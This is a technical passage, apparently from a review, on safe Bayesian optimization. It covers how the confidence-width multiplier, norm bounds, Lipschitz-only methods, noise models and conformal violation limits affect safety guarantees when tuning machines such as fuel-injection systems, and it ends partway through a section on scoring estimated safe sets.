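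Training uses only simulated data. The computer draws thousands of pairs of functions from GPs, one for the task output and one for safety, with different length-scales and noise levels. The safety functions' prior mean is positive in the middle of the input space and falls toward the border, so that the simulated experiments can start from safe inputs there in the middle. The network carries out an experiment of random length on each pair, and training adjusts its parameters to raise the average score.

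Li and colleagues generate the functions by adding up waves with random frequencies. The computer can evaluate such a sum at any input the network selects, whereas the standard way to draw values from a GP slows with every new input.

The score for one measurement is

−ln p(y) − ln max(γ, P(z < 0)).

p(y) is the probability density that the GP assigned to the task reading y before the measurement, so surprising readings score higher. The average of the first term is the entropy from the rule of Schreiter and colleagues. P(z < 0) is the GP's probability that the safety reading will be below the threshold of zero, and γ is the tolerated risk, which Li and colleagues set to 5 percent. Reducing the risk raises the score until the risk reaches 5 percent, and reducing it further has no effect on the score.

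This score does not rule out risky measurements. Raising the risk from 5 to 10 percent lowers the score by ln 2, or 0.69, and doubling the standard deviation of the predicted task reading raises it by the same amount. The network can therefore learn to accept twice the tolerated risk for twice the uncertainty, and ten times the uncertainty would offset a risk of 50 percent. If γ is zero, safety dominates the score. In a test with two inputs, networks trained with γ set to zero were safer but collected data that led to worse models.

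Li and colleagues compared the network with GP-based learners that used the entropy rule and a required safety probability of 95 percent. They tested both on two artificial functions, aerodynamic data from a booster rocket, data from an engine, and the simulated rail-pressure system with seven inputs. They repeated each test five times. On every task, more than 95 percent of the network's measurements were safe. The models learned from its data were about as accurate as those of the GP-based learners on most tasks, and slightly less accurate on one artificial function and on the rail pressure.

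The network was 10 to 600 times faster. On the rail-pressure system, it needed less than 0.1 seconds per choice, while the fastest GP-based method needed about 8.4 seconds. Part of this gap comes from the test setup, because the GP-based learner had to score a pool of a million possible paths. The speedup also matters only if the experiment is fast. If each measurement on a test bench takes several minutes, eight seconds of computing adds little delay.

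Training the network took about 2.5 hours for two inputs, 4 hours for three and 12 hours for seven, on a desktop computer with one graphics card. The time it saved over a learner that fits an ordinary GP made up for the training time after 45 to 75 experiments (9 to 15 tasks of five runs each). The same network can be used for different systems with the same number of inputs if they resemble the simulated functions. For the rail pressure, Li and colleagues adjusted the simulated length-scales to a plausible range for that system, which made that network less general.

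The network is fast, but it does not produce an explicit safe set. It returns one input without a confidence interval or a probability that the input is safe, so an engineer cannot see how close the input is to the limit or which alternatives the learner rejected. Changing the tolerated risk requires training a new network. The method also has no theoretical safety guarantee. Li and colleagues respond that the guarantees of other methods usually assume the right GP settings from the start, which users rarely have. That is true, but a GP-based learner rejects any input that fails its safety test, while the network has only been trained to avoid such inputs on simulated functions. Its training included few cases with a seed near the border or a safety function that is lowest in the middle.

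A compromise is to use the training score directly in a GP-based learner. Li and colleagues tried this and found no clear difference from the usual rule with a fixed safety requirement, although the score makes the search easier by removing the constraint. An engineer could also keep the network and check each of its proposals with a GP before measuring. This would bring back the computation needed to fit the GP, but not the search through all possible inputs.

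## What happens when the confidence interval is too narrow

A GP-based learner's safety depends on its confidence intervals. If the lower bound at an input is above the safety threshold while the true value is below it, the learner counts the input as safe and may measure there, whichever rule it uses to choose measurements. The width multiplier β is the main protection against this error, but hardly anyone who runs these algorithms uses the value that the proofs require.

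### Fixed multipliers

Fiedler and colleagues (2024) wrote that every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants they knew of replaced the theoretical β with a rule of thumb. They list a constant of 2 for the first quadrotor experiments, 3 for GoSafe and 4 for its successor. The original SafeOpt paper does not give its setting for β, but they infer from the paper's description that it also used a rule of thumb.

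Berkenkamp and colleagues warn that the theoretical β can be too conservative for experiments, and they suggest two alternatives. The user can replace the maximum information gain in the formula with the gain from the measurements actually taken, which preserves the guarantee, or set β to a constant, which does not.

A multiplier of 2 can be far below what the theory requires for a particular machine. If the safety function has an RKHS norm of 10, the determinant formula gives a β of at least 10, even without its noise term.

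### How often a multiplier of 2 fails

Fiedler and colleagues measured the effect in two experiments. In the first, they generated 100 random functions of one input, each with a norm of 10 under a squared exponential kernel with a length-scale of 0.14. For each function, they drew 10,000 data sets of 100 readings each, with normally distributed noise of variance 0.01. They fitted a GP with the correct kernel to each data set and checked whether the band μ ± 2σ contained the whole function. Across the 100 functions, the band missed part of the function in an average of 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets, with a standard deviation of 3,882.

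This standard deviation is very large. If the failure counts had been spread evenly between 0 and 10,000, it would have been about 2,900, and the highest value possible with this average is about 4,450. Most counts must therefore lie near 0 or 10,000, which means that the band almost always held for most functions and almost always failed for a sizeable minority. An engineer with one machine does not know which group its function belongs to. If it belongs to the second group, repeating the measurements with fresh noise would not help much, because the band would usually fail again.

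The design of the test may explain part of this. In the preprint, the functions are defined on the interval from −2 to 2, but all readings lie between 0 and 1. Fiedler and colleagues give the interval as 0 to 1 in the journal version. If the preprint is right, three quarters of the interval had no data. Far from the readings the band is ±2, and a function with a norm of 10 can go well beyond that. Such a function would leave the band in every data set, but in a region that a cautious learner might never enter.

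The second experiment tested whether these errors lead to violations. A wrong interval causes no violation if the learner never measures there or if g is above the threshold there. Fiedler and colleagues generated a function in the same way and set h to the function's mean minus 0.2 standard deviations, which would make about 58 percent of the inputs safe if the function's values were normally distributed. They gave SafeOpt a Lipschitz constant 10 percent above the steepest slope they had measured, and again used normal noise with a variance of 0.01. They ran SafeOpt 10,000 times with β = 2 from random safe starting points, and it measured at least one unsafe input in 2,862 of those runs.

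That function was an unusually bad case. Across all 100 functions in the paper, the worst case was 28.62 percent and the average was 3.95 percent. The average better reflects what a typical user of β = 2 would have experienced in this test. But a frequentist guarantee has to hold for every function that meets its assumptions, so a promise of safety should be judged against the worst case.

### A valid multiplier and its cost

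As a first repair, Fiedler and colleagues propose Real-β-SafeOpt, which runs SafeOpt with a β that the theory supports. It recalculates β after each reading with the determinant formula, so the user has to supply the kernel, a limit on the size of the noise and an upper bound B on the norm. It had no violations in 10,000 runs on the function that had caused 2,862 failures, using the true norm and a failure probability of 1 percent.

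The table gives the results for all 100 functions, each with a true norm of 10. Final performance is the function's value at the setting the learner would recommend, rescaled so that the safety threshold is 0 and the function's maximum is 100.

| Setting | Runs that never started | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.8 |
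| Real-β-SafeOpt, B = 2.5 | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.38% | 88.8 |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0 | 0 | 82.5 |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, B = 20 | 68.3% | 0 | 0 | 76.7 |

Even with the correct norm, almost a third of the runs never started. With the paper's noise settings for its main comparison, β is between 10 and about 11, so the interval is at least five times as wide as with β = 2. Doubling B stopped more than two thirds of the runs.

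Under the guarantee, at most 1 percent of runs for each function may have a violation. When B was too low, the rate was 13 percent for the worst function, although it was only 0.86 percent across all runs. With B = 2.5, β is between 2.5 and about 3.5, so the formula in effect produces another arbitrary constant.

Fiedler and colleagues argue that it makes no sense to compare the performance of Real-β-SafeOpt with that of a fixed β, because a user who found the constant by trial and error could have run unsafe trials, and one who chose it out of habit has relaxed the safety requirement. They are right about the guarantees, but someone choosing between the two will still want to know how their performance differs. In this test, Real-β-SafeOpt performed about six points worse, and many more of its runs never started.

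### Why engineers cannot supply the norm

Real-β-SafeOpt replaces the difficulty of choosing β with that of choosing B, the bound on the RKHS norm. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known ways of expressing this norm and found none that lets an engineer turn ordinary engineering knowledge into a number. For many kernels, for example, the norm is a weighted total of the frequencies in the function, with high frequencies weighted most. An engineer may know that the rail pressure varies smoothly with speed, but cannot tell from this whether B should be 5 or 50.

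The RKHS norm also depends on the kernel. Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, give the norm of the same sine wave under three Matérn kernels of increasing smoothness as 4.5, 21 and 65. Even someone who knew the exact curve could not state its norm without choosing a kernel.

Even noise-free readings give only a lower bound on the true function's norm, because the GP's mean has the smallest norm of any function that passes through them. The true function could have a narrow dip between two readings, which would raise its norm without changing either reading. A safe learner needs an upper bound on the norm to rule out such a dip.

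Choosing a very high B to be safe does not work because the learner gets stuck, as the table shows. Fiedler and colleagues add that users cannot judge what counts as a very high value. They conclude that safety should not depend on this bound when no violation is acceptable.

### Safety from a slope and a noise limit

Their second repair is an algorithm called Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization (LoSBO). It needs a known Lipschitz constant L and a known limit E on the size of the noise. Suppose the learner reads z at an input x. The noise can have raised the reading by at most E, so g(x) is at least z − E. On the way to another input x′, g can fall by at most L·d(x, x′). Therefore

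g(x′) ≥ z − E − L·d(x, x′),

and x′ is safe if the right side is at least h. After each reading, the learner adds every input that passes this test to its estimated safe set and never removes any. Since the seed inputs are safe, every later input is safe too. This holds with certainty if L and E are correct, and the GP plays no part in it.

In the fuel-system example, the pressure changes by at most 1 MPa per 100 rpm. If the sensor is always accurate to within 0.3 MPa, a reading of 15 MPa at 2,000 rpm means the true pressure is at most 15.3 MPa. That leaves 2.7 MPa below the limit, so every speed from 1,730 to 2,270 rpm is safe.

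LoSBO still uses a GP to choose where to measure within this set. A poor β or kernel can still waste measurements but can no longer cause a safety violation, so the user is free to adjust both during the run.

A safe input close to the safety limit can give a reading below h, and this false alarm might shut down a test bench. To prevent this, Fiedler and colleagues suggest setting E to twice the noise limit, which gives the same rule as the earlier method of Sergeyev and colleagues.

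E must be a true limit on the noise. If the noise is normal and the user sets E to three standard deviations, about one reading in 740 is too high by more than E. Over 100 readings, the chance of at least one such error is 13 percent, but an error leads to a violation only if the learner then measures at an unsafe input that it judged safe because of the error.

LoSBO also lacks SafeOpt's proof that the learner will eventually cover the reachable safe set, because that proof relies on using the GP to determine which inputs are safe. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO explores some functions badly, though they found none in their tests. For example, if the GP's confidence interval is too narrow at an input on the edge of the safe set, the learner might sample elsewhere, even though one more reading there could have come out higher and extended the set.

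### How LoSBO compared with Real-β-SafeOpt

The main comparison used 100 functions with a norm of 10, and each function had 10,000 runs of 20 measurements. The noise was uniform between −0.01 and 0.01, E was 0.02, and LoSBO used β = 2 for exploration. LoSBO had no safety violations, and only about 0.02 percent of its runs failed to start. Its final performance was 90.9, compared with 82.5 for Real-β-SafeOpt with the correct norm and 76.7 with a norm bound of twice that value. With a norm bound of 2.5, Real-β-SafeOpt reached 88.8 but was no longer safe. The ranking was the same for rougher functions generated with a Matérn kernel. Fiedler and colleagues attribute LoSBO's lead to its low β, which makes it explore optimistically without risking safety.

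The test favored LoSBO in two ways. The noise was very small, so subtracting E made little difference. Both algorithms also received a Lipschitz constant calculated from the function itself and only 10 percent too high. No engineer would have such a constant for a new machine. If the constant were several times too high, LoSBO's steps would shrink in proportion. Fiedler and colleagues acknowledge that a very conservative L inhibits exploration, just as a very conservative norm bound does, and they consider this unavoidable with any numerical assumption made in advance.

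The dispute over whether users can know L, described earlier, extends to the noise limit, which *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* treats as equally unknown. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, leave it to practitioners to judge both assumptions case by case. Stenger and colleagues suggest estimating L with a sensitivity analysis or a simulation, and report that a Lipschitz-based safe algorithm has since tuned a car's steering controller.

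### More inputs

Like SafeOpt, LoSBO needs a grid, which limits it to about three inputs. A variant called LoS-GP-UCB avoids the grid by using the simple shape of LoSBO's safe set and dropping the computation of expanders, the step that required the grid. The safe set consists of the seed and, for each reading z, a ball of radius (z − E − h)/L around the measured input. The learner searches each ball for the highest upper confidence bound, using a standard optimizer started from several points, and measures at the best input it finds. The searches are independent, so they can run in parallel.

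On one-input functions, this version did slightly worse than LoSBO and better than Real-β-SafeOpt. Fiedler and colleagues also tried it on standard test functions with two, six and ten inputs, taking 100 measurements per run. They compared it only with random search on these functions, so the tests show that the method runs with ten inputs but give little evidence of how good it is.

### Kernel parameters fitted to early readings

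So far, we have assumed that the learner has the correct kernel. In practice, software usually fits the kernel's length-scale and the variances to the readings. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that this is normal for an existing data set but known to work poorly when the learner uses the same GP to decide where to measure. The resulting confidence intervals may then fail to contain the true function.

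A safe learner is especially likely to misjudge the length-scale because its first readings all lie close to the seed. With a prior standard deviation of 1, the values of g at two inputs a tenth of a length-scale apart typically differ by about 0.1. If the length-scale were four times as long, they would differ by about 0.025. Noise of standard deviation 0.1 adds an error of standard deviation 0.14 to the difference between two readings, so a few readings are hardly enough to distinguish the two length-scales.

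With h = 0 and β = 2, an exact value of 1 certifies inputs up to 0.47 length-scales away as safe. If the fitted length-scale is four times too long, the learner certifies inputs up to 1.9 true length-scales away. The risk at that distance is 2.3 percent under the fitted GP but 43 percent under the correct one.

Readings from safe areas can also be unrepresentative of the rest of the function. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* points out that functions tend to be roughest in unsafe areas. Its example is a system whose deviation from rest is multiplied by a constant *a* at every step. At *a* = 0.9999 the deviation slowly dies out, and at *a* = 1.0001 it grows without limit. A length-scale fitted on the stable side would give little warning of this change.

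Fiedler and colleagues ran Real-β-SafeOpt with a length-scale four times too long. They report violations in 12.57 percent of all runs, but also 943 violating runs out of 10,000, or 9.43 percent, for the worst function. These figures contradict each other, because the worst function can't have a lower violation rate than the average. Both are far above the permitted 1 percent. With a length-scale five times too short, Real-β-SafeOpt and LoSBO explored less well. Using a squared exponential kernel for functions generated with a Matérn kernel made almost no difference as long as the length-scale was right.

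A better norm bound B does not necessarily compensate for a wrong length-scale. With squared exponential kernels, a function in the RKHS for one length-scale may lie outside the RKHS for another, and then no finite B is valid.

The usual precaution is to fix the kernel parameters before the run. Stenger and colleagues list many studies that did so, including one by Schillinger and others in 2017, and find that a Matérn kernel with short length-scales is the most common choice. A short length-scale makes the interval widen quickly away from the data. Stenger and colleagues also cite a 2019 study by Wischnewski and others, who reported that wrong GP parameters caused safety violations.

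On the fuel-injection system, Zimmer and colleagues added the two precautions described earlier: a pessimistic prior mean and a first batch of measurements around an expert's starting point.

Stenger and colleagues admit that it is not always clear how to find fixed parameters for a truly unknown system. In *Meta-Learning Priors for Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Rothfuss, Koenig and colleagues propose learning the GP's prior from offline data. This can fail if the earlier data are misleading. In the 13-input engine test, fixed settings learned from the older engine led to by far the most violations.

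### The record on real robots

Practitioners can answer that a fixed multiplier β has worked. Stenger and colleagues list successful uses of SafeOpt and its variants on quadrotors, a rotating drive, a Furuta pendulum and a legged robot. Fiedler and colleagues accept this record and call a fixed β a useful heuristic.

Critics object that choosing β by trial and error does not meet the requirement SafeOpt was designed for. If no violation is allowed, the user can't try β = 2 and raise it after seeing what happens. A laboratory can repair a drone and start again with a wider interval, but a physician choosing stimulation settings for a patient has no such trial phase.

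The successes are also weaker evidence than they seem. If 4 percent of runs contain a violation, as in the simulations with β = 2, there is about a two-in-three chance that ten runs will have no violations. A few demonstrations on a few machines could easily miss a risk of this size. The simulated functions may have been harder than those of typical controllers, though, and nobody has measured the failure rate on real hardware over thousands of runs.

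The two sides have since moved closer. The 2026 review by Stenger and colleagues has authors from both, including Angela Schoellig, who worked on the quadrotor experiments, and Johanna Menn and Sebastian Trimpe, who worked on LoSBO. They write that constant multipliers often invalidate the guarantees but may still produce useful "cautious" behavior, which is close to what Fiedler and colleagues concluded in 2024. A fixed β is therefore reasonable where an occasional violation is acceptable, but users should not describe the result as guaranteed.

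### Estimating the norm

Another group keeps the norm bound but estimates it from data. In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, the learner generates 1,000 random functions that fit its readings and calculates their norms. It discards roughly the 80 largest norms and uses the next largest as B, unless a neural network trained on simulated runs outputs a higher value. As readings accumulate, the random functions become more alike and the bound tightens. The learner also estimates separate norms for small regions around its data, an idea from the earlier *PACSBO*. A function is often smoother within a small region than over the whole input space, so a local bound allows larger steps.

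On a test function with a norm of 5, the new algorithm stayed safe and found the optimum. SafeOpt measured unsafe inputs when its norm bound was 1 and was too cautious to find the optimum when the bound was 25. On a real Furuta pendulum, the new algorithm improved the controller over 30 rounds without a safety violation.

The method's guarantee assumes that the true function's norm can be treated as another draw from the same distribution as the norms of the random functions. The paper concedes that this essentially makes the method Bayesian. In a check on 200 artificial functions, the bound was too low only twice, but those functions were also random sums of kernels, which made the check unusually favorable to the assumption. The guarantee is also loose. With the settings used in the experiments, the guaranteed probability of a safe run is only 89 percent, and that guarantee holds with 99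 percent confidence.

Wenzel and colleagues, who include Fiedler and that algorithm's lead author, Abdullah Tokmak, estimate a function's norm from readings on finer and finer grids. For each grid, they calculate the norm of the smoothest function that passes through the readings. This norm rises toward the true one at a rate known from theory for Matérn and similar kernels, so they can extrapolate to the limit. In 16 cases with a known norm, their upper estimate was too low only once, by 0.002 percent. The method does not cover the squared exponential kernel.

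It also needs up to 513 noise-free readings for one input and 6,561 for two, all taken without any safety restriction. A learner that could take such readings on a machine would not need safe exploration. The method is useful for functions that a computer can evaluate, and Wenzel and colleagues applied it to the control law of a simulated chemical reactor. An engineer could use it on a simulator to get a first value for B, but would then have to assume that the real machine is no rougher than the simulated one.

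Many new algorithms still take the norm or a bound on it as given, including those in *Towards safe control parameter tuning in distributed multi-agent systems* and *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, both from 2025. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the bound B to the difference between the real system and a prior model. A good simulator makes that difference smaller, so a smaller B is enough, but the user still has to know how small B can be.

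## Other kinds of noise and safety values that are only estimated

The guarantees so far depend on the noise as well as on the safety function. Most of them require R-sub-Gaussian noise, a class that includes normal and bounded noise. The exact condition on the noise w in a reading is

E[exp(λw)] ≤ exp(λ²R²/2) for every number λ.

LoSBO instead assumes a strict limit on the noise. Some measurements satisfy neither assumption, and in some applications nobody can measure the safety value.

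### Noise outside the standard assumption

Heavy-tailed noise produces very large errors too often for any value of R. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann give network delays and radar measurements as examples in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*. A Student's t distribution with ten degrees of freedom looks almost normal on a graph, but errors of more than five standard deviations are about 400 times as common as under a normal distribution. One such error can make an unsafe input look safe. In the running example, with a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.25, a first reading that is 3 too high raises the estimate by 2.4.

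The less a user knows about the noise, the wider the interval has to be. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* gives separate formulas for several classes of noise. For 1,000 inputs, one round and δ = 0.05, the multiplier on the noise part of the interval is 4.8 if the noise is sub-Gaussian. If the user knows only the noise's variance, the multiplier is 200, because the formula must allow for rare, very large errors. An intermediate class, sub-exponential noise, includes some distributions that describe errors in wind power forecasts. However, these formulas assume inputs fixed in advance, so they do not strictly cover an active learner.

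Another remedy is to discard extreme readings. *Bayesian Optimization under Heavy-tailed Payoffs* (Chowdhury and Gopalan, 2019) does this for optimization without a safety limit. It replaces a reading with zero if its size exceeds a cut-off, which rises slowly as readings accumulate. If the mean square of a reading is at most 1.25, the cut-off is 1.1 in the first round and 3.5 in the hundredth. The user therefore needs to know a bound on this mean square, which requires a bound on g. For a safe learner with h = 0, the method can also turn a genuine warning of −4 into a reading exactly at the threshold, so the interval has to be wide enough to compensate.

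Noise can also change with the input. In controller tuning, Stenger and colleagues attribute the noise to disturbances and differences in the starting state, and an aggressive controller may amplify these more than a gentle one. In *Risk-averse Heteroscedastic Bayesian Optimization*, Makarova, Usmanova and colleagues (2021) estimate the noise variance during the run. Their learner takes several readings at each input and fits a second GP to the sample variances. It then uses the upper confidence bound on the variance to calculate the interval for the function.

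Estimating the variance takes many readings. With normal noise and a true variance of 0.25, the estimate from ten readings has a standard deviation of 0.12, and at ten readings per input, a campaign of 25 readings would cover only two inputs. The proof also assumes that the errors in the sample variances are sub-Gaussian, which is false for normal noise because the sample variance then follows a scaled chi-squared distribution. Makarova and colleagues designed the method to find settings with good and consistent results, not to keep within a safety limit.

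### The largest of many simulated errors

Tokmak, Schön and Baumann cover all these kinds of noise with one method, provided that a computer can draw samples from the noise distribution. They also assume that the user knows the RKHS norm of g. In each round t, the computer draws m noise values and uses the largest absolute value as the bound bₜ on the real noise. For one safety function, m is the smallest number for which

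(1 − ν)^m ≤ 6κ/(π²t²).

Here ν is the accepted chance that the real noise exceeds the bound, and κ is the chance, over all rounds, that the simulated values give too low a bound. With the paper's settings of ν = 0.1 and κ = 0.001, the computer draws 71 values in the first round and 158 in the hundredth. If the noise depends on the input, the computer draws them from the noise distribution for that input.

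The width multiplier is then

β = B + √(λ/s²) · √(b₁² + … + bₜ²),

where B is the norm, s² is the GP's noise variance and λ is the largest eigenvalue of Kₜ(Kₜ + s²I)⁻¹, which is always below 1. The formula allows for the worst case, in which every error is as large as its bound and all of them push the estimate in the same direction. As a result, averaging repeated readings helps much less than usual. The table shows this for the running example with B = 1, noise spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, and all readings at one input. The determinant formula uses δ = 0.05.

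| Readings | Half-width βσ, simulated noise bounds | Half-width βσ, determinant formula |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 0.55 | 0.22 |

With more readings, the first half-width approaches 0.5 and the second approaches zero. A learner using simulated noise bounds may therefore never learn g accurately enough to cover the reachable safe set. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann say that their guarantee of finishing in finite time requires β to grow no faster than √t, and they observed such growth in one experiment. But in this example, the half-width doesn't approach zero even when β grows only as fast as √t.

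The safety proof also has a gap. The theorem's guarantee, that the run is safe with probability at least 1 − ν at a confidence of 1 − κ, covers all rounds together, but the sampling step limits the chance that an error exceeds its bound to ν in each round separately. With ν = 0.1, ten of 100 real errors could exceed their bounds. The interval may still hold, because it depends only on the sum of the squared bounds, but the proof does not show how often. A user could close the gap for 100 rounds by setting ν to 0.001. The computer would then draw about 16,600 values in the last round, which takes very little time for a standard distribution.

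In a test with uniform noise, the new method did about as well as a standard safe learner. In another test, the noise was x/5 times a Student's t variable with ten degrees of freedom, for a positive input x. The standard learner measured unsafe inputs and the new method did not. But the standard learner used R = 0.00001, although the noise at x = 1 had a standard deviation of 0.22. This test therefore shows the danger of underestimating the noise by a factor of more than 20,000, and gives little evidence about heavy tails. The new method also tuned two settings of a simulated robot arm for 200 rounds without a violation, assuming normal noise.

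### Random functions instead of a norm bound

In *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*, Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026) also remove the norm bound. They model g as a sum of fixed basis functions, such as cosines or copies of a kernel, with random coefficients. The user chooses the basis functions and the distributions of the coefficients and the noise.

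In each round, the computer draws many sets of coefficients and noise values. It adjusts each set of coefficients as little as possible so that the resulting function passes through the readings minus the simulated noise. At each input, the lowest and highest values among these functions are the lower and upper bounds in the confidence rule. This calculation uses neither β nor a Lipschitz constant. With suitable basis functions, it also works for a function with jumps, which ordinary GP kernels represent badly.

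The number of sampled functions must be large enough for the band to contain the true function with probability 1 − ν, at confidence 1 − κ. With 1,000 inputs, ν = 0.1 and κ = 0.001, the classical theory requires 21,338 functions, because it counts the upper and lower bound at every input as separate unknowns. In one example, however, only 41 of these functions touched the edge of the band anywhere. A newer version of the theory uses this count after sampling. It needed a final batch of 674 functions, or 1,877 including earlier attempts, and gave a narrower band over most of the range.

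The guarantee assumes that, given the readings, the true function follows the same distribution as the adjusted functions. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this distribution generally differs from the one Bayes' rule would give. After one reading of 1 in the running example, the adjusted functions average 1 at that input, while the GP's estimate is 0.8. Differing readings at the same input cause another problem, because no function can pass through both. Adding a constant to the diagonal of the matrix that the computer inverts fixes this. If the coefficients and the noise are normally distributed, the right constant turns the method into sampling from an ordinary GP.

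The learner tuned two settings on a real Furuta pendulum for 20 rounds without violating the limits on the arm and pole angles, and the pole swung much less afterwards. With ν = 0.1 in each round, the guarantee would have allowed about two violations, so one such run is weak evidence that the band was reliable.

### Limiting the share of violations

A different approach is to accept some violations and control how many there are. Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, use a technique that widens or narrows intervals in response to past errors. Their learner keeps a running score Δ, which it updates after each measurement by

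Δ ← Δ + η(e − a),

where e is 1 after a violation and 0 otherwise, η sets the speed of adjustment, and a is slightly below the permitted violation rate α. The next β is the multiplier at which a normal distribution has probability Δ of lying within ±β standard deviations. A score of 0.95 gives a β of about 2. At a score of 1 or more, β is infinite and the learner measures only at its seed inputs.

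For 100 measurements with α = 0.1, η = 2 and a starting score of zero, a is 0.086. The learner begins with β = 0 and accepts any input whose estimate reaches the threshold. The first violation raises the score to 1.83, so the learner spends the next five rounds at its seed. After that, as long as there are no more violations, β falls and the learner becomes less cautious. β is 2.2, then 1.3, then 0.9, and it returns to zero six rounds after it was 2.2.

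If the safety readings are exact, the share of violations never exceeds α over the whole run. This holds for any function g, even with a completely wrong GP, as long as the seed inputs are safe. The GP still determines how useful the measurements are. But the guarantee is easy to satisfy, since even a learner that explored recklessly would meet it by returning to its seed for good after ten violations.

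Because of noise, a reading just above zero may come from an unsafe input. Zhang and colleagues therefore count every reading below a positive level ω as a violation. They choose ω so that the chance of noise alone reaching it is at most 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/T), where T is the number of measurements. For T = 100, δ = 0.1 and normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, ω is 1.54. If g is 1 at the seed, 86 percent of readings there would count as violations, and the learner would soon be stuck. The method is much more practical when the noise is small compared with the safety margin at the seed.

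The user has to know the probability of large positive errors or estimate it from noise samples. In the example, the estimate needs at least 1.35 million samples for 95 percent confidence under the paper's formula, because the relevant probability is only about 0.001.

In simulations with exact safety readings and a length-scale three times too long, SafeOpt's violation rate exceeded 30 percent for a substantial part of the run, while the conformal learner stayed below its 30 percent limit. When SafeOpt had the correct kernel and norm, it had no violations in 20 measurements and reached about 83 percent of the best possible value. The conformal learner, with a limit of two violations, reached 84.5 percent. Zhang and colleagues also recommended 100 films to each of ten users and counted a rating below 4 as a violation. SafeOpt, with a guessed norm bound, recommended some films rated below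 4 despite its target of zero violations, while the conformal learner stayed within its permitted violation rates. On a simulated chemical reactor with noisy safety readings, the conformal learner met its target at every noise level, but SafeOpt did so only when the noise was large enough to make it cautious.

### Ten percent in a run of 100 measurements

Suppose an engineer takes 100 measurements and sets the tolerated risk to 10 percent. Under SafeOpt's guarantee, the probability of any violation among the 100 measurements is at most 10 percent. The scenario-programming theorem states the same bound, but its proof has a gap.

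With function-based uncertainty quantification, the 10 percent risk applies to each measurement, so the guarantee allows about ten violations per campaign on average. If every measurement independently had the full 10 percent risk, only one campaign in 38,000 would have no violations. With exact readings, the conformal learner never has more than ten violations in a campaign, though it could have ten every time. With noisy readings, up to one campaign in ten may have more than ten.

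The conformal guarantee does not help if the first violation destroys the engine, because the learner has no rounds left to correct β.

### When nobody can observe the safety value

In a clinical trial, a new treatment may count as safe if the patient does about as well as under the standard treatment. But each patient receives only one treatment, so nobody sees both outcomes. Avery, da Silva and Jensen (2026), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies*, extend the conformal method to this case. If higher outcomes are better, their safety function is

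g = Y_new − Y_standard + ω,

where ω is now the loss that the user will tolerate. They replace the unobserved Y_standard with an upper bound that holds with probability 1 − ε.

This bound comes from data on past patients who received the standard treatment. Part of the data trains a prediction model, and the rest shows how far outcomes exceed the predictions. Suppose the model predicts that the standard drug would lower a patient's blood pressure by 10 millimeters of mercury. If the outcome exceeded the prediction by at most 6 for 99 percent of past patients, the upper bound is about 16. With a tolerance of 2, the new drug has to lower the pressure by at least 14. Using the prediction alone would set the requirement at 8, which could often be too low.

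A worse prediction model therefore makes the learner more cautious but not less safe. The second part of the data must also contain enough patients, at least 99 for ε = 0.01. With fewer, the upper bound is infinite and every new treatment counts as a violation.

The upper bound can still be too low, so some violations go unnoticed. To allow for them, Avery and colleagues lower the permitted rate of detected violations from α to

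α′ = (α − ε)/(1 − ε).

For α = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, α′ is 0.04. If the safety rule compares the new treatment with four standard treatments, the four risks add up to 0.04, and α′ drops to 0.01.

With the correction, the limit on violations holds only approximately and on average, whereas under the original conformal method with exact readings it held in every run. In a run of 100 with α = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the limit is ten. The learner permits at most nine detected violations and misses up to one more on average, but an unlucky run could have three missed violations, for a total of 12.

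The past patients must also resemble the new ones. If the trial moves to a hospital with older patients, Avery and colleagues give more weight to older patients in the earlier data. In their sensitivity tests, the upper bounds became unreliable when the weights were wrong. For gradual changes, they use the standard treatment in every other round to keep the data current, which leaves half as many rounds for new treatments.

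Avery and colleagues tested the method with film ratings and a simulated chemical reactor, using α = 0.1, ε = 0.01 and ten random repetitions. Violations stayed below the permitted rate, and most detected violations were false alarms. With a very small tolerance, the learner often fell back on the standard choice. They caution that limiting the violation rate is not enough for most high-risk uses, including medicine.

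### What an engineer would need to know

The table compares the methods for the fuel system, with a noisy pressure sensor and a limit of 18 MPa. In the last row, the limit is instead the pressure the old controller would have produced. Every method also needs a safe seed.

| Method | Knowledge about the pressure | Knowledge about the noise |
|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt with the determinant formula | Kernel and a bound on the norm | Sub-Gaussian, with a bound on R |
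| LoSBO | Maximum slope | A strict limit |
| Scenario programming | Kernel and norm | A distribution to sample from at each input |
| Function-based uncertainty quantification | A realistic distribution of random functions | A distribution to sample from at each input |
| Conformal method | Nothing further for the safety guarantee | A bound on the chance of large errors |
| Conformal method with an estimated baseline | Comparable data from the old controller | Exact readings of the new pressure |

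The engineer can collect noise samples safely by repeating measurements at the seed, but these samples describe the noise only at that setting. If the pressure fluctuates more at high speeds, a noise model based on a low-speed seed will underestimate the noise in the higher-speed region the learner is about to explore.

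## Measuring the safe set and the record in experiments

Engineers can rarely check whether the assumptions behind a safety guarantee hold for their own machine, so the practical case for these methods depends largely on tests. Researchers score these tests in several ways, and how cautious a run looks can depend on which score they use.

### Scoring the estimated safe set

Suppose 600 of the 1,000 inputs in the input space are truly safe. By the end of a run, the learner has certified 420 inputs as safe, but six of those are unsafe.

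| | Certified | Not certified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly safe | 414 | 186 | 600 |
| Truly unsafe | 6 | 394 | 400 |
| Total | 420 | 580 | 1,000 |

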